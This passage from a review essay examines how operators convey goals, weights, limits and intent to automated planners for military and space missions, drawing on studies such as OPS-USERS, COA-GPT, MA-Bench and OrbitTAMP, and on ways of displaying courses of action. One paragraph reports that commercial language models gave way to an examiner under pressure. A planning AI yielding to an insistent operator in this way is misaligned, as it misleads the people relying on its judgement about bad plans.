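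Clare and colleagues think constantly switching goals made errors more likely, though they also consider inexperience, too little training and poor design. Radio-button users changed the objective function an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for checkbox users. They made at least one change in 67% of their visits to the comparison screen, compared with 36% for checkbox users. In his thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling* (2010), Clare had argued that matching the planner's goals to the operator's could save mental steps. Having to express several goals one at a time may have added some of those steps back.

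The ban on attacks was a limit, but the interface treated it as a choice of weights. The planner assigned attacks only if the operator selected that goal, and the operator then had to approve the launch. Both safeguards depended on the same person remembering the ban. Locking the attack option until the rules changed would have been a simple fix.

#### Awareness, workload and satisfaction

The team measured situation awareness by asking questions in a chat window and checking whether participants correctly relabelled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. Checkbox users answered the questions more accurately than radio users. They also did better than the fixed group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Both groups with adjustable goals relabelled targets more accurately than the fixed group. Clare and colleagues attribute this to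 people being more involved in the mission when they managed the goals.

The extra controls added no measurable workload. The groups were busy for similar shares of the mission and rated their workload similarly. In the changing mission, checkbox users answered both timed chat questions faster than the fixed group did, and radio users answered one of them faster, which suggests some spare attention. The groups showed no such difference in responding to prompts to create search tasks.

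Checkbox users rated their own performance and confidence highest, but the groups did not differ in their satisfaction with the planner's schedules. Four of the ten radio users complained in writing about having to choose a single goal. One checkbox user wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

It's hard to know how much the adjustable weights helped. In the changing mission, as Clare and colleagues acknowledge, the fixed group had a formula that couldn't be adjusted to the new orders, so that comparison was uneven. They also leave open whether participants simply chose better weights than the designers had. If so, better default weights might work as well without an operator adjusting them.

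#### Related experiments and flight tests

*Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) analyzes two experiments, including operators' changes to the objective function. It also reports outdoor flight tests of a scheduling system in which people and software worked together, which provided evidence on how vehicle failures and an uncertain environment affect such a system. The simulated missions had been easier, with sensors that never missed a target or raised a false alarm.

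*The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of people guiding a decentralised planner. Human help made no significant difference to tasks that needed precise, rapid calculation. This result supports letting operators control the goals and leaving the calculation to the software.

An experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues also review, gives less support to adjustable weights. Six participants planned a mission for several unmanned aircraft before it began. Some interfaces let them weight five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of available missiles used. Their instructions stressed high target value and short mission time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. Participants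 still rated the interface that gave them the most control highest, and trusted its solutions more.

They may have been right to prefer it. Participants said afterwards that they had applied their own tolerance for risk. The scoring ignored risk, so a plan that gave up ten minutes to avoid a missile site would lose points even if a commander would have chosen it. The experiment had six participants and no agreed measure of a good plan, so it can't show whether the weights helped.

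### Policies that take weights as an input

OPS-USERS could apply new weights immediately because its planner recalculated the schedule. A reinforcement-learning policy normally can't do this because the weights shaped its reward during training. Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this problem by making the weights an input to the policy, $\pi(a \mid s, w)$, which chooses an action $a$ from the state $s$ and the weights $w$. Training software usually draws new weights for each practice run and uses them to score the policy. The operator can then change the weights during a mission without retraining the policy.

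The STARS team tried a version based on universal successor features. Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum, $R = \phi \cdot w$. Here $\phi$ is a list of separate rewards for one step, such as points inspected and fuel burned. For each possible action, a network predicts how much of each reward will follow over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

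$$\psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \phi_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right], \qquad Q_w(s,a) = \psi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The predictions $\psi$ are the successor features, and $Q_w$ is the value of the action under the current weights. In an invented example, moving in close has predicted scores of 0.8 for inspection and −0.6 for fuel, while drifting has 0.5 and −0.1. With weights of 0.7 on inspection and 0.3 on fuel, moving in has the higher value, 0.38 to 0.32. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, drifting has the higher value, 0.14 to −0.04. The new weights change only the final multiplication, not the network's predictions.

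That multiplication isn't enough, because the predictions assume a particular way of flying after the first action, and the best way of flying depends on the weights. The "universal" version therefore also feeds the weights into the network, so it can learn different predictions for different priorities.

#### What the STARS team found

Cannon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inspection of a satellite with 100 points on its surface. They gave each part of the reward its own network and compared the results with those of a common training algorithm, soft actor-critic. Some agents had fixed weights, while others accepted a range of weights. These are the average fuel results at the end of training for agents that flew with the run time assurance filter:

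| Agent | Fuel use (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, fixed weights | 191.8 ± 200.4 |
| Successor features, fixed weights | 10.9 ± 13.5 |
| Successor features, adjustable weights | 29.5 ± 41.9 |

The paper reports a fuel reduction of up to 18 times, which appears to come from comparing the two agents with fixed weights. The adjustable agent used about a sixth as much fuel as the soft actor-critic agent with fixed weights, but nearly three times as much as its fixed-weight counterpart. Soft actor-critic with adjustable weights did worst, with fuel use that climbed early in training and stayed high.

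The advantage also depended on the filter. Without it, the two methods used similar amounts of fuel. Late in training, the adjustable successor-feature agent's inspection score fell from 1.99 to 1.77, which Cannon and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting by a very large network. One result does favour adjustable weights. Successor-feature agents trained on a wide range of weights used less fuel than those trained on a narrow range, whereas soft actor-critic agents used more fuel when trained on the wide range.

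An operator mainly needs to know whether raising the weight on fuel makes the satellite use less of it. Hobbs and colleagues credit the study with directing agents to match an operator's weights, but no operators took part, and the published results show average fuel use during training without breaking it down by the weight on fuel.

The results also suggest what the team may have meant by calling the method too immature for the interface. The adjustable agent's fuel use varied by more than its average, so a forecast based on that average would often have been badly wrong. Some of the variation may have come from differences in the weights, as intended, but the study doesn't separate that part from the rest.

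### Does the agent follow the weights?

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested in three games whether raising the weight on a goal raised the reward for it. They trained agents to accept weights and ran the best ones at 30 evenly spaced settings. They measured the relationship with a rank correlation, where 1 means the reward always rises with the weight, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reward always falls as the weight rises.

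| Game | Correlation for each of three goals |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |
| A team battle game | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |

In Tetris, all three controls worked. When the researchers shifted the weight halfway through a game from dropping pieces quickly and making combinations to rotating pieces, the agent, after a short delay, began rotating them far more. In Snake, one control worked almost perfectly, but giving more weight to eating the remains of other snakes reduced the reward the agent earned for doing so. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that a badly designed reward caused this. In the team game, the weight on destroying towers had almost no effect.

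The usual test scores did not reveal these faults. One of them, hypervolume, measures how much of the space of possible results an agent's solutions dominate. In Snake and the team game, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights scored higher on it than the agent that accepted them. A satellite agent could also score well in its developers' tests while its fuel slider had no effect, and the operator would have no reason to suspect a problem. Running the agent in simulation at 30 settings would expose the problem before anyone built the slider. The test should cover each goal separately, because an average could hide one control that works backwards.

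Researchers have recently applied the same idea to humanoid robots. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) describes a single policy that users steer by changing the weights, and evaluates it with hypervolume and expected utility, two of the criticised scores. *PCHC* (2026) keeps the rewards for essential parts of the task outside the user's weights, so that a user who cares only about saving energy can't remove them. A spacecraft designer could do the same with collision avoidance. But the essential reward only shapes training, so it can't replace a filter that checks each command.

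A search in October 2026 found no experiment in which operators steered a policy like this on a military or space mission. Clare and colleagues used a planner that recalculated its schedule after every change, so their results may not apply to a network that may not have learned to respond to changes.

### Learning weights from choices

People may not think in weights. Hanson and colleagues, whose work Clare and colleagues also review, found that operators planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought less about numerical optimisation than about their overall goals. Software can show operators pairs of plans and work out the weights from their choices, so that they don't have to supply numbers.

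If the operator prefers inspection path B to path A, saving 2.4 units of fuel must be worth 30 extra minutes, so a unit is worth at least 12.5 minutes. If the operator also prefers B to C, saving another 1.6 units is not worth another 30 minutes, so a unit is worth at most 18.75 minutes. These two answers narrow the exchange rate between fuel and time to a small range, and adding a path D does not change it. Real people are not always consistent, so practical methods treat each answer as evidence and allow for mistakes.

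Some pairs reveal much more than others. Asking the operator to choose between C and D would reveal little, because everyone who cares about time picks C. *CRED* (2026) is a method for choosing informative pairs. In its user study, participants saw two robot trajectories at a time and picked the one they preferred, six times per task. In one task, navigation, the weights covered path length and the distance over surfaces such as grass and asphalt. Participants found *CRED*'s pairs easier to judge than those from the alternatives, and the work less mentally demanding. The researchers used reference weights to measure how accurately the method learned, which is a sensible check but doesn't show that operators would be happy with plans built from their own answers.

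*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses choices between pairs of trajectories to train a model of the reward for each goal, which helps when designers can't write a good formula for a goal such as smooth flying. Each comparison comes with a set of weights, because which trajectory is better may depend on the priorities. A judge can also mark a pair as equal or unclear. The trained policy still takes weights as an input, so someone has to supply them.

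Choices are also a poor way to discover limits, which are easier to ask for at the start. Suppose the operator from the earlier example will never spend more than 5 units of fuel but hasn't said so. Choosing B over A and B over C fits that limit, but it also fits having no limit and an exchange rate between 12.5 and 18.75 minutes a unit. The planner then finds a path that takes 10 minutes and uses 6.5 units. Compared with B, it saves 60 minutes for 2.9 extra units, or almost 21 minutes a unit. Because this is above the inferred range, the software recommends the path without indicating any uncertainty, even though it would use up the operator's fuel reserve.

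## Can operators state their intent through plays, sketches or plain language?

Weights and limits set how a planner trades minutes against fuel, but they leave out the reason for the mission. Armed forces state that reason in the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) uses the Australian definition of intent as a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The statement often covers constraints, assumptions and resources too. Subordinates who know the intent can act sensibly when the situation changes and no new order arrives.

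An operator could set the same weights on time and fuel for two missions with different purposes. For example, an interceptor may be ten minutes from meeting an unknown aircraft when the aircraft turns away from the carrier. The interceptor can go home if the purpose was to protect the carrier, but it should follow if the purpose was to find out who the aircraft belonged to.

Sequence is also hard to express in numbers. An operator inspecting a damaged satellite may want distant photographs before a close approach, in case there is loose debris, but a weighted sum of total time and fuel may be much the same in either order. Some prohibitions, such as a minimum distance, can be written as a number, but others can't. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on military planning, describes a fictional crisis in which US forces protect Cuban civilians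 while staff officers prepare plans for regime change. The staff must keep the two apart "in fact and in perception", which no keep-out zone can express.

### Calling a play

A play is a named task template that the operator and the software already share. The idea comes from team sports, where a captain calls a play by name and the players know their parts. Researchers were designing such a "playbook" for unmanned combat aircraft by 2002, and Miller and Parasuraman described the general approach in 2007 as a delegation interface. The operator delegates tasks to the software much as a supervisor does to a trained subordinate, giving instructions in as much detail as time allows.

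Each named play has a model of the task that breaks it into steps. "Inspect a point" might involve choosing a vehicle, flying there, aiming a sensor and sending back pictures. The operator can call the play and leave every step to the planner, or specify some details, such as the sensor and the direction of approach, and let the planner fill in the rest. Operators have time to specify many details before a mission, but in flight they may give only the play's name and a place.

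The US Air Force used this approach in IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one operator directs unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats to defend a base. Its planner combined engineered reasoning and routing algorithms and was not a learned planner. Suppose a guard reports movement near a building outside the fence. One call would go roughly like this:

1. The operator picks the play for inspecting a point from the air and marks the building, using a mouse, a touchscreen or speech.
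2. The software recommends a vehicle, taking account of arrival time, fuel and conditions such as weather.
3. A routing algorithm finds the shortest path that avoids no-fly zones.
4. The operator looks at the proposed vehicle and route, then accepts them or changes a detail, such as the vehicle, and gets a new plan.
5. Once the vehicle is moving, the software monitors the play and warns the operator if, for example, it will arrive late.

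Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that the IMPACT system helped operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively. Two IMPACT experiments on combined speech, touch and mouse control used fourteen people who knew unmanned vehicles or base defence, making them more relevant participants than the usual student volunteers. In an earlier evaluation of play calling, participants liked having several input methods but wanted to switch between them partway through a call, for instance by speaking the name of the play and then touching the map.

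A play specifies a sequence of actions, and designers can build prohibitions into it, but it conveys the operator's purpose only as far as its name does. For example, an operator may want a drone to be seen so that anyone near a building leaves. An inspection play may instead send the drone along the shortest route, at a height where nobody notices it. The operator would need a "show presence" play, which someone would have to have written beforehand.

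### COA-GPT, a planner that takes written orders

A large language model needs no list of plays, so an operator can ask it for anything that fits in a sentence. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a planner of this kind that they built at the Army Research Laboratory. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is now several generations old, and did not train it for the task. Everything it needed went into the prompt:

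- its role, as an assistant that helps a commander develop COAs;
- the mission, which was to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map;
- the terrain, including the names and coordinates of four bridges;
- every friendly and hostile unit, with an identification number, a type and a position;
- two permitted commands, one to move to a point and attack anything on the way, the other to attack a particular unit;
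- a few sentences of doctrine that list forms of manoeuvre and types of offensive and defensive task.

Some versions also received a map image. The model returned a COA as structured text, with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The summary had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others.

Other software drew the commands as arrows on a map for the commander and translated them into orders for the simulator. The simulator does not use the prose summary, so a commander needs to check the arrows as well.

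To change a plan, the commander types what should be different and the model writes a new COA. This is quick and needs no training, but the commander has to check the parts they didn't mention, because the model rewrites those too.

#### The StarCraft II test

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with units modified to resemble tanks, infantry and aircraft. COA-GPT commanded 16 units against 17. The enemy units held fixed positions at the crossings, except for one aviation unit that followed a set patrol. Each friendly unit received one command at the start and followed it to the end.

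The score added 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, the score included no points for seizing the objective, so a plan could score highly without achieving the mission's purpose.

Working from text alone, COA-GPT averaged a higher score than any of the reinforcement-learning agents from earlier research that it was compared with. Before feedback, the version with a map image only matched them. After feedback, the best version averaged 3.4% less than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

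COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while destroying about as many enemies as the learned agents. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most enemies. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT may have lost more units because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert and the learned agents could adjust throughout the battle.

Each average covers 50 simulated battles, but these came from only five plans, each run ten times. The game has little randomness, so most of the variation came from differences among this small sample of plans. COA-GPT's advantage in preparation time is clearer, since it wrote a plan in seconds, whereas the strongest learned agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Goecks and Waytowich expect COA-GPT to adapt to new terrain and forces without retraining, but they tested it on only one map.

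#### Who gave the feedback?

The "human feedback" in this experiment was two fixed messages, which Goecks and Waytowich used for every plan to keep the comparison fair. In the first, they told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the second, they told it to send only the scout to a particular bridge and to split the remaining non-aviation units into two groups to advance on the enemy's two artillery units.

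Together, those messages gave a job to every unit in the friendly force, which consists of two aviation units, one scout and 13 others. The model chose little more than how to divide the 13. By the end, the plan was largely a human plan that the model had put into the right format. This probably also explains why feedback made the scores less variable, since five plans that follow the same instructions tend to be similar.

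The experiment therefore shows that the model could follow two specific corrections and that they worked on this map, but not whether a commander looking at a plan would notice its weaknesses and ask for the right change. Goecks and Waytowich don't say how many people reviewed the plans or whether any were serving officers. They didn't measure trust, workload or judgement. The published prompt is also written to produce one COA at a time, so the experiment didn't test choosing among several.

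*IFPV* (2026) describes a system that turns a commander's written mission into several candidate plans made of timed actions, such as moves, weapon launches and escorts. The system then runs a candidate against a simulated opponent that responds, which is a better check on whether the plan would work than a battle against fixed defenders.

### Drawing on a shared map

In the 2024 test, the feedback had to give a bridge's coordinates and name one of the software's commands, whereas an officer with a map would just circle the bridge. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, COA-GPT was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders at several levels of command could direct the system in a similar way, by drawing on a shared map through an interface from the company Hyssos Tech. Amar Marathe, who manages the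 COA-GPT program, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle.

A sketch on a map shows where an operator wants units to act, but it shows why and when less clearly. An arrow across a bridge could mean an attack, a feint or a patrol, and two arrows don't show which unit moves first. Standard military symbols can resolve some of this ambiguity if the software recognises them correctly. On a shared map, a colleague can also see the arrow and object to it, which isn't possible in a private chat with a language model.

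A search in October 2026 found no published results on how well this worked. The DVIDS article describes aims and next steps, including more feedback from soldiers, but contains no measurements. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), an announcement from the end of the exercise, declared Next Generation Command and Control ready to spread across the force, but that is a much larger system, meant to replace the Army's command software.

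The exercise's design may also make its results hard to interpret. It had more than 9,700 participants, and Colonel Shaun Conlin explains in the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* that it allowed far more "free play" than earlier, strictly controlled experiments. Free play can show whether a tool works in field conditions, but it makes it much harder to tell whether drawing on the map led to better plans than typing would have.

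Researchers don't appear to have compared plays, drawings and text using the same operators and mission, so the comparison below is partly a judgement.

| Method | Ambiguity | Speed | How the operator can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Low for anything on the list, but the list is finite | A name, a place and perhaps a few changes | Compare the proposed vehicle and route with a familiar template |
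| Drawing | Low for places and routes, higher for purpose and timing | A few strokes | See whether the software put the right symbols in the right places |
| Plain language | Can express purpose, but words such as "near" and "secure" leave room for error | Quick to write, often slow to get right | Inspect the finished plan, unless the software restates the order first |

A wargame at the US Army Command and General Staff College suggests how long text can take. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* reports that 32 student officers used a language model to play out COAs, and that turns averaged about 20 minutes, including follow-up prompts. Playing with dice is much slower, at about two turns a day. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build the tool, said her team had to learn not to accept the first answer and to ask increasingly precise questions. Although the model was simulating outcomes rather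 than planning, operators who write orders for a planner can expect some of the same work.

### What language models miss

Automated planning from written orders depends much more on reading the text. Park and colleagues propose software that uses text analysis to extract the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks from the order. A brigade's planner would have to cover the intent of both the division and the corps above it. The commander also identifies inferred tasks, which the order doesn't mention but the mission requires. Park and colleagues want this phase to be the most precise.

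Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, measured how well language models do this. They gave 20 models ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and asked for a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements in advance. The best model got 62% of them right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate depended heavily on where the answer was:

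| Where the answer was | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several documents | 49% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

Constraints and restraints, the things a force must do and must not do, had the highest pass rate of any planning step, at 72%. Even so, an operator who gives a planner a list of prohibitions will expect it to preserve more than 72% of them.

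A keyword count classed about 60% of the failures as omissions and under 2% as incorrect or unsupported statements, and left 28% unclassified. In one case, a table in the documents named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners". That phrase is accurate, and an officer reading quickly would have no reason to question it, but it is too vague to plan from. In each analysis, the models also made three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

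These documents were much longer than a typed command, and some models lost points because of the word limit. There is no human score for comparison. Another language model graded the documents, and it agreed with four trained planners about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. If trained planners disagree about whether a text meets a requirement, an operator and a planner can also disagree about what an order requires.

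A planner that agrees too readily with its operator is also a risk. In early 2026, Kevin Boyce, John Nagl and Kristan Wheaton gave four commercial models the US Army War College's oral examination. All four passed, but over the long conversations their answers got worse and they tended to give way to the examiner under pressure (Small Wars Journal, 2026). This evidence is indirect, because an exam isn't a planning session. Still, when an operator insists on a bad route, the planner needs to keep pointing out the problem.

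Repeating an order may not produce the same result either. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot about military documents it could summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got additional suggestions for no apparent reason. At the time, Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the 2024 version of COA-GPT. Newer models may be more consistent.

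### Reading the intent back

Before planning, the planning software can restate the operator's order as explicit goals, limits and priorities, which the operator then confirms or corrects. Pilots similarly repeat an air traffic controller's clearance so that the controller can catch a mistake before the aircraft moves.

*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could let operators state their intent in plain language when one satellite approaches another. A language model converts a written command into a record with fixed fields and leaves blank whatever the command doesn't mention. Other software fills in the blanks and computes a trajectory. In one example, the command was to drift towards the target, stay near it for one orbit and withdraw to a point ahead of it, all within five orbits, giving fuel priority over observation.

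| Part of the record | From the command | Filled in by other software |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres | Drift in, stay near, withdraw ahead | |
| Time for each | Blank, 1 orbit, blank | 2.5, 1 and 1.5 orbits |
| Total time | At most 5 orbits | 5 orbits |
| Priorities | Fuel, then observation | |
| Keep-out distance | Blank | 30 metres, the default |

An operator reading this could spot a wrong number and could also see that nobody had chosen the keep-out distance. The empty boxes matter because they make omissions visible. Omissions are common, and people notice them less easily than errors on the page.

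The record also stores the operator's priorities as a ranking. The planner compares plans on fuel first and moves to the next priority only when two plans use almost the same amount. This enforces a strict order of priority, which a weighted sum can't do.

The language model must build its record from 13 named manoeuvres, so the system is in effect a playbook that accepts commands in plain language. Takubo and colleagues also had the same model write the waypoints itself, without this structure. It rarely produced a trajectory that matched the command, partly because it often reached its length limit before giving an answer.

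They tested the full system on 300 commands made from templates, so they knew the right record for each. The table shows how often each method got the whole record right on commands it hadn't seen. The fixed rules matched words and phrases without a language model.

| Method | Familiar phrasing | Terse radio style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a large OpenAI model | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 78% | 70% |
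| Ministral3-8B, a small model | 70% | 71% |
| Fixed rules | 92% | 57% |

The small models matter because a spacecraft might be able to carry one. An automatic check that sent faulty records back for revision raised Qwen's score from 75% to 88% on the commands used for development. Such a check can catch a record that contradicts itself or the command's explicit wording, but not a sensible record of something the operator didn't mean.

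A valid trajectory doesn't rule out that kind of error either. With radio-style commands, the fixed rules led to a valid trajectory 85% of the time but satisfied the command only 60% of the time. About one command in four therefore produced a trajectory that met the safety limits but didn't satisfy the command, and a run time assurance filter would not intervene in those cases.

The 98% figure is probably a best case, because real operators contradict themselves and leave out what they think is obvious. No operators took part in the study, so it can't show whether they would read the record carefully or simply approve it. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some records and counting how many operators catch them.

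In OrbitTAMP, the read-back is the record the planner uses, and later stages can't overwrite what the command specified, so an operator who checks it is checking the real input. If a chatbot replies that it will put fuel first, that sentence may have no connection to the settings the planner uses.

No field in the record holds the purpose of the mission. Designers could add one, but a planner could copy "protect the carrier" into it and still send the interceptor to chase the unknown aircraft. It would be more useful to ask the operator a question whose answer depends on the purpose, such as whether the interceptor should follow if the aircraft turns away.

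## How should courses of action be displayed, and how many?

After receiving a usable order, a planner returns one or more COAs, and the operator must work out how they differ. How hard that is depends partly on the display format, such as a map, table, graph or timeline, and partly on how many COAs are on the screen.

### Maps

A route on a map shows where a vehicle will go and what it will pass on the way. An operator can see, without reading any numbers, that an interceptor would cross restricted airspace or that two satellites would fly close together. St. John and colleagues considered a map essential for their interception display, partly because tactical decision makers already give maps much of their attention. But a route line doesn't show fuel use, and several lines are hard to tell apart when they follow the same corridor.

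The line also has to match the path the vehicle will take. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes an Army control screen for robotic combat vehicles that showed only a line connecting the vehicle to its destination. The crew couldn't tell whether the vehicle would go through a city's alleys or drive around the city. The researchers replaced the line with the full route from a search algorithm, not a learned planner. Ten civilian employees of the Army Research Laboratory then drew the path they expected the vehicle to follow. Their average error was about 83% lower with the new display, but with that display they only had to trace a line they had just seen. The errors with the old display are more informative, because they show how far a crew's expectations can be from the real route.

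Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, tested the effect of adding figures and graphs to a map with colour-coded routes. Participants recruited through a university guided a simulated squad through a town and chose among three routes at each of ten stops. One group saw the routes in green, yellow or red. A second group also saw the figures for each route in text boxes and a bar graph. A third group saw all of this and a graph projecting resource use to the end of the mission.

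In the first experiment, 60 people managed only the soldiers' energy and their time. Everyone finished with enough energy, whichever display they had. In the second, another 60 people also had to conserve a robot's battery and fuel:

| Display | Average total decision time | Ran too low on battery or fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured routes | 92 seconds | 12 of 20 |
| With figures and a bar graph | 158 seconds | 5 of 20 |
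| With projections as well | 183 seconds | 3 of 20 |

The colours combined energy and time, so red could mean that a route used a lot of energy, was slow, or both. The colour-only group had no figures for the energy or time a route would take. The other groups took longer to decide at first, but by the tenth stop they were almost as fast as the colour-only group.

The projections added little. The difference between five failures and three is too small to mean much, and most participants didn't find the projections useful, which Wright and colleagues think may be due to poor training. With the fullest display, participants no longer agreed on which source to use. Many of those who failed relied on sources that didn't suit the task, such as gauges showing how much they had left rather than how much the next route would use.

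### Tables and spider graphs

A table gives each COA a row and each measure a column. To find the COA that uses the least fuel, the operator reads down one column. It's much harder to tell from a row of separate numbers whether a COA is good overall, and a table doesn't show where the vehicle will go.

To decide what to put in such a table, St. John and colleagues started with 14 factors that matter when choosing an interceptor, supplied by four former Navy personnel with experience of shipboard air defence. The team reduced these to range, weapons, fuel and the availability of a tanker aircraft. Some entries were codes, such as the weapons code 123, which meant one Sidewinder missile, two AMRAAMs and three Phoenixes. Factors outside the formula, such as an inexperienced pilot, went on electronic "sticky notes" that the next shift could also read.

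The alternative was a spider graph for each COA. It starts as an octagon representing neutral values. Good values push the shape outwards in blue, and bad ones cut into it in red. An operator can recognise a generally strong COA by its shape, but will find it harder to compare the fuel of five aircraft across five shapes.

The team considered placing either format beside the map or on top of it, and rated the four combinations as good (+), bad (−) or mixed (0) for seven purposes:

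| Purpose | Table beside map | Table on map | Graphs beside map | Graphs on map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the map | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Reading values | + | + | + | 0 |
| Judging one COA as a whole | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Relating COAs to the map | − | 0 | − | + |
| Ranking COAs | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Comparing COAs on one factor | + | + | 0 | − |
| Room for a large map | − | + | − | + |

The table on the map is the only layout without a bad rating, but the designers rated the layouts themselves and no operators tested them. Counting the ratings also gives every purpose equal weight. St. John and colleagues say the graphs on the map might be best if an operator mostly needs to relate COAs to the map.

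Their "Trust but Verify" idea is that operators should be able to check automation as thoroughly as conditions demand, and it doesn't depend on those ratings. The display should always show enough for a quick check without clicking, so that even a busy operator will make one. Operators with more time or doubts can then open the details.

With the intruder, a quick look at the top-ranked aircraft might show that it has enough fuel to intercept but not to escort. If an escort seems likely, the operator can look at the tanker entry and find that the tanker is busy. For a deeper check, the operator would examine the fuel estimate itself, or whether a data link was down when the software made it. St. John and colleagues left it to future work to test whether these features reduce complacency.

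*Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) compared bar charts with pie charts for showing how far a plan had drifted from what the operator wanted. The 12 participants found the state and priority of each measure faster with bar charts and preferred them. The test concerned monitoring a plan rather than choosing one, and it didn't include tables or spider graphs.

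### How to read a parallel coordinates plot

An ordinary graph can show the trade-off between two measures, such as time and fuel. Giuliano and Johnston, who worked on scheduling at the Space Telescope Science Institute and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, point out in *Visualization Tools for Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2010) that the number of graphs grows quickly as measures are added. Four measures need six graphs to cover every pair, and eight need 28. It is also hard to follow one option from graph to graph.

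A parallel coordinates plot shows all the measures together, with a vertical axis for each measure and a line crossing all the axes for each option. Suppose an operator has four ways to inspect a damaged satellite. The number in brackets is the option's height on the axis, where 100 is the best of the four and 0 is the worst.

| Option | Time | Fuel | Damage seen | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
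| Close pass | 40 min (100) | 6 units (0) | 90% (80) | 20 m (0) |
| Wide loop | 100 min (40) | 2 units (100) | 60% (20) | 220 m (100) |
| Wait for sunlight | 140 min (0) | 3 units (75) | 100% (100) | 100 m (40) |
| Slow loop | 120 min (20) | 4 units (50) | 50% (0) | 180 m (80) |

The line for the close pass starts at the top of the time axis, falls to the bottom for fuel, climbs to 80 for damage seen, and falls again for distance. The wide loop's line does roughly the reverse. The two lines cross between the time and fuel axes, which shows a trade-off, since the faster option burns more fuel. The slow loop's line lies below the wide loop's on every axis, so the wide loop dominates it.

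Lines visibly cross only between neighbouring axes. In this plot, time and closest approach are at opposite ends, so the operator can't easily see that the fastest option also flies closest. Placing those two axes side by side would show it. MITRE's *Multicriteria Option Comparison Application (MOCA)* (2024), a patent, describes a chart that puts the criteria in order of importance and bases their weights on that order. An operator could then set priorities by ranking the measures, without choosing numerical weights.

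A plot could also let the operator drag a marker up the distance axis to hide every option that passes closer than 50 metres. Many tools offer less control. Oral et al. (2023) surveyed 88 visualisation tools for decision making and found that users often had little flexibility to change the options and criteria on display, and that few tools helped people express their preferences.

Scaling each axis to run from the worst option to the best can also mislead. If all four options used between 2 and 2.1 units of fuel, the plot would still spread them from top to bottom. Printing the real values on the axes helps, but fixed scales help more, as with weights.

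#### The Army's Comparator Display

Perelman and colleagues built a similar chart, the Comparator Display, for choosing routes for robotic vehicles. It has a column for each measure, such as fuel use, radio signal or avoidance of possible bombs, and each route has a coloured symbol in every column. A higher symbol means a better score, and a final column combines the scores. They based the design partly on an earlier study by Behymer's group, in which people compared plans on a given measure faster with a plot than with a chart or matrix.

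In the first version, heights were relative to the shortest route, which participants found hard to understand. The next version calculated the height of a route with cost $x$ as

$$f(x) = \left(2 - \frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right) + \left|\min\left(2 - \frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)\right|$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the lowest cost among the routes and the last term uses the lowest value of the bracket among them. Two routes with costs of 10 and 12 would have heights of 1.8 and 1.6. If the planner adds a third route with a cost of 20, they drop to 1.0 and 0.8, although neither has changed. Perelman and colleagues themselves say the axis must stay consistent from one use to the next, and this formula doesn't achieve that.

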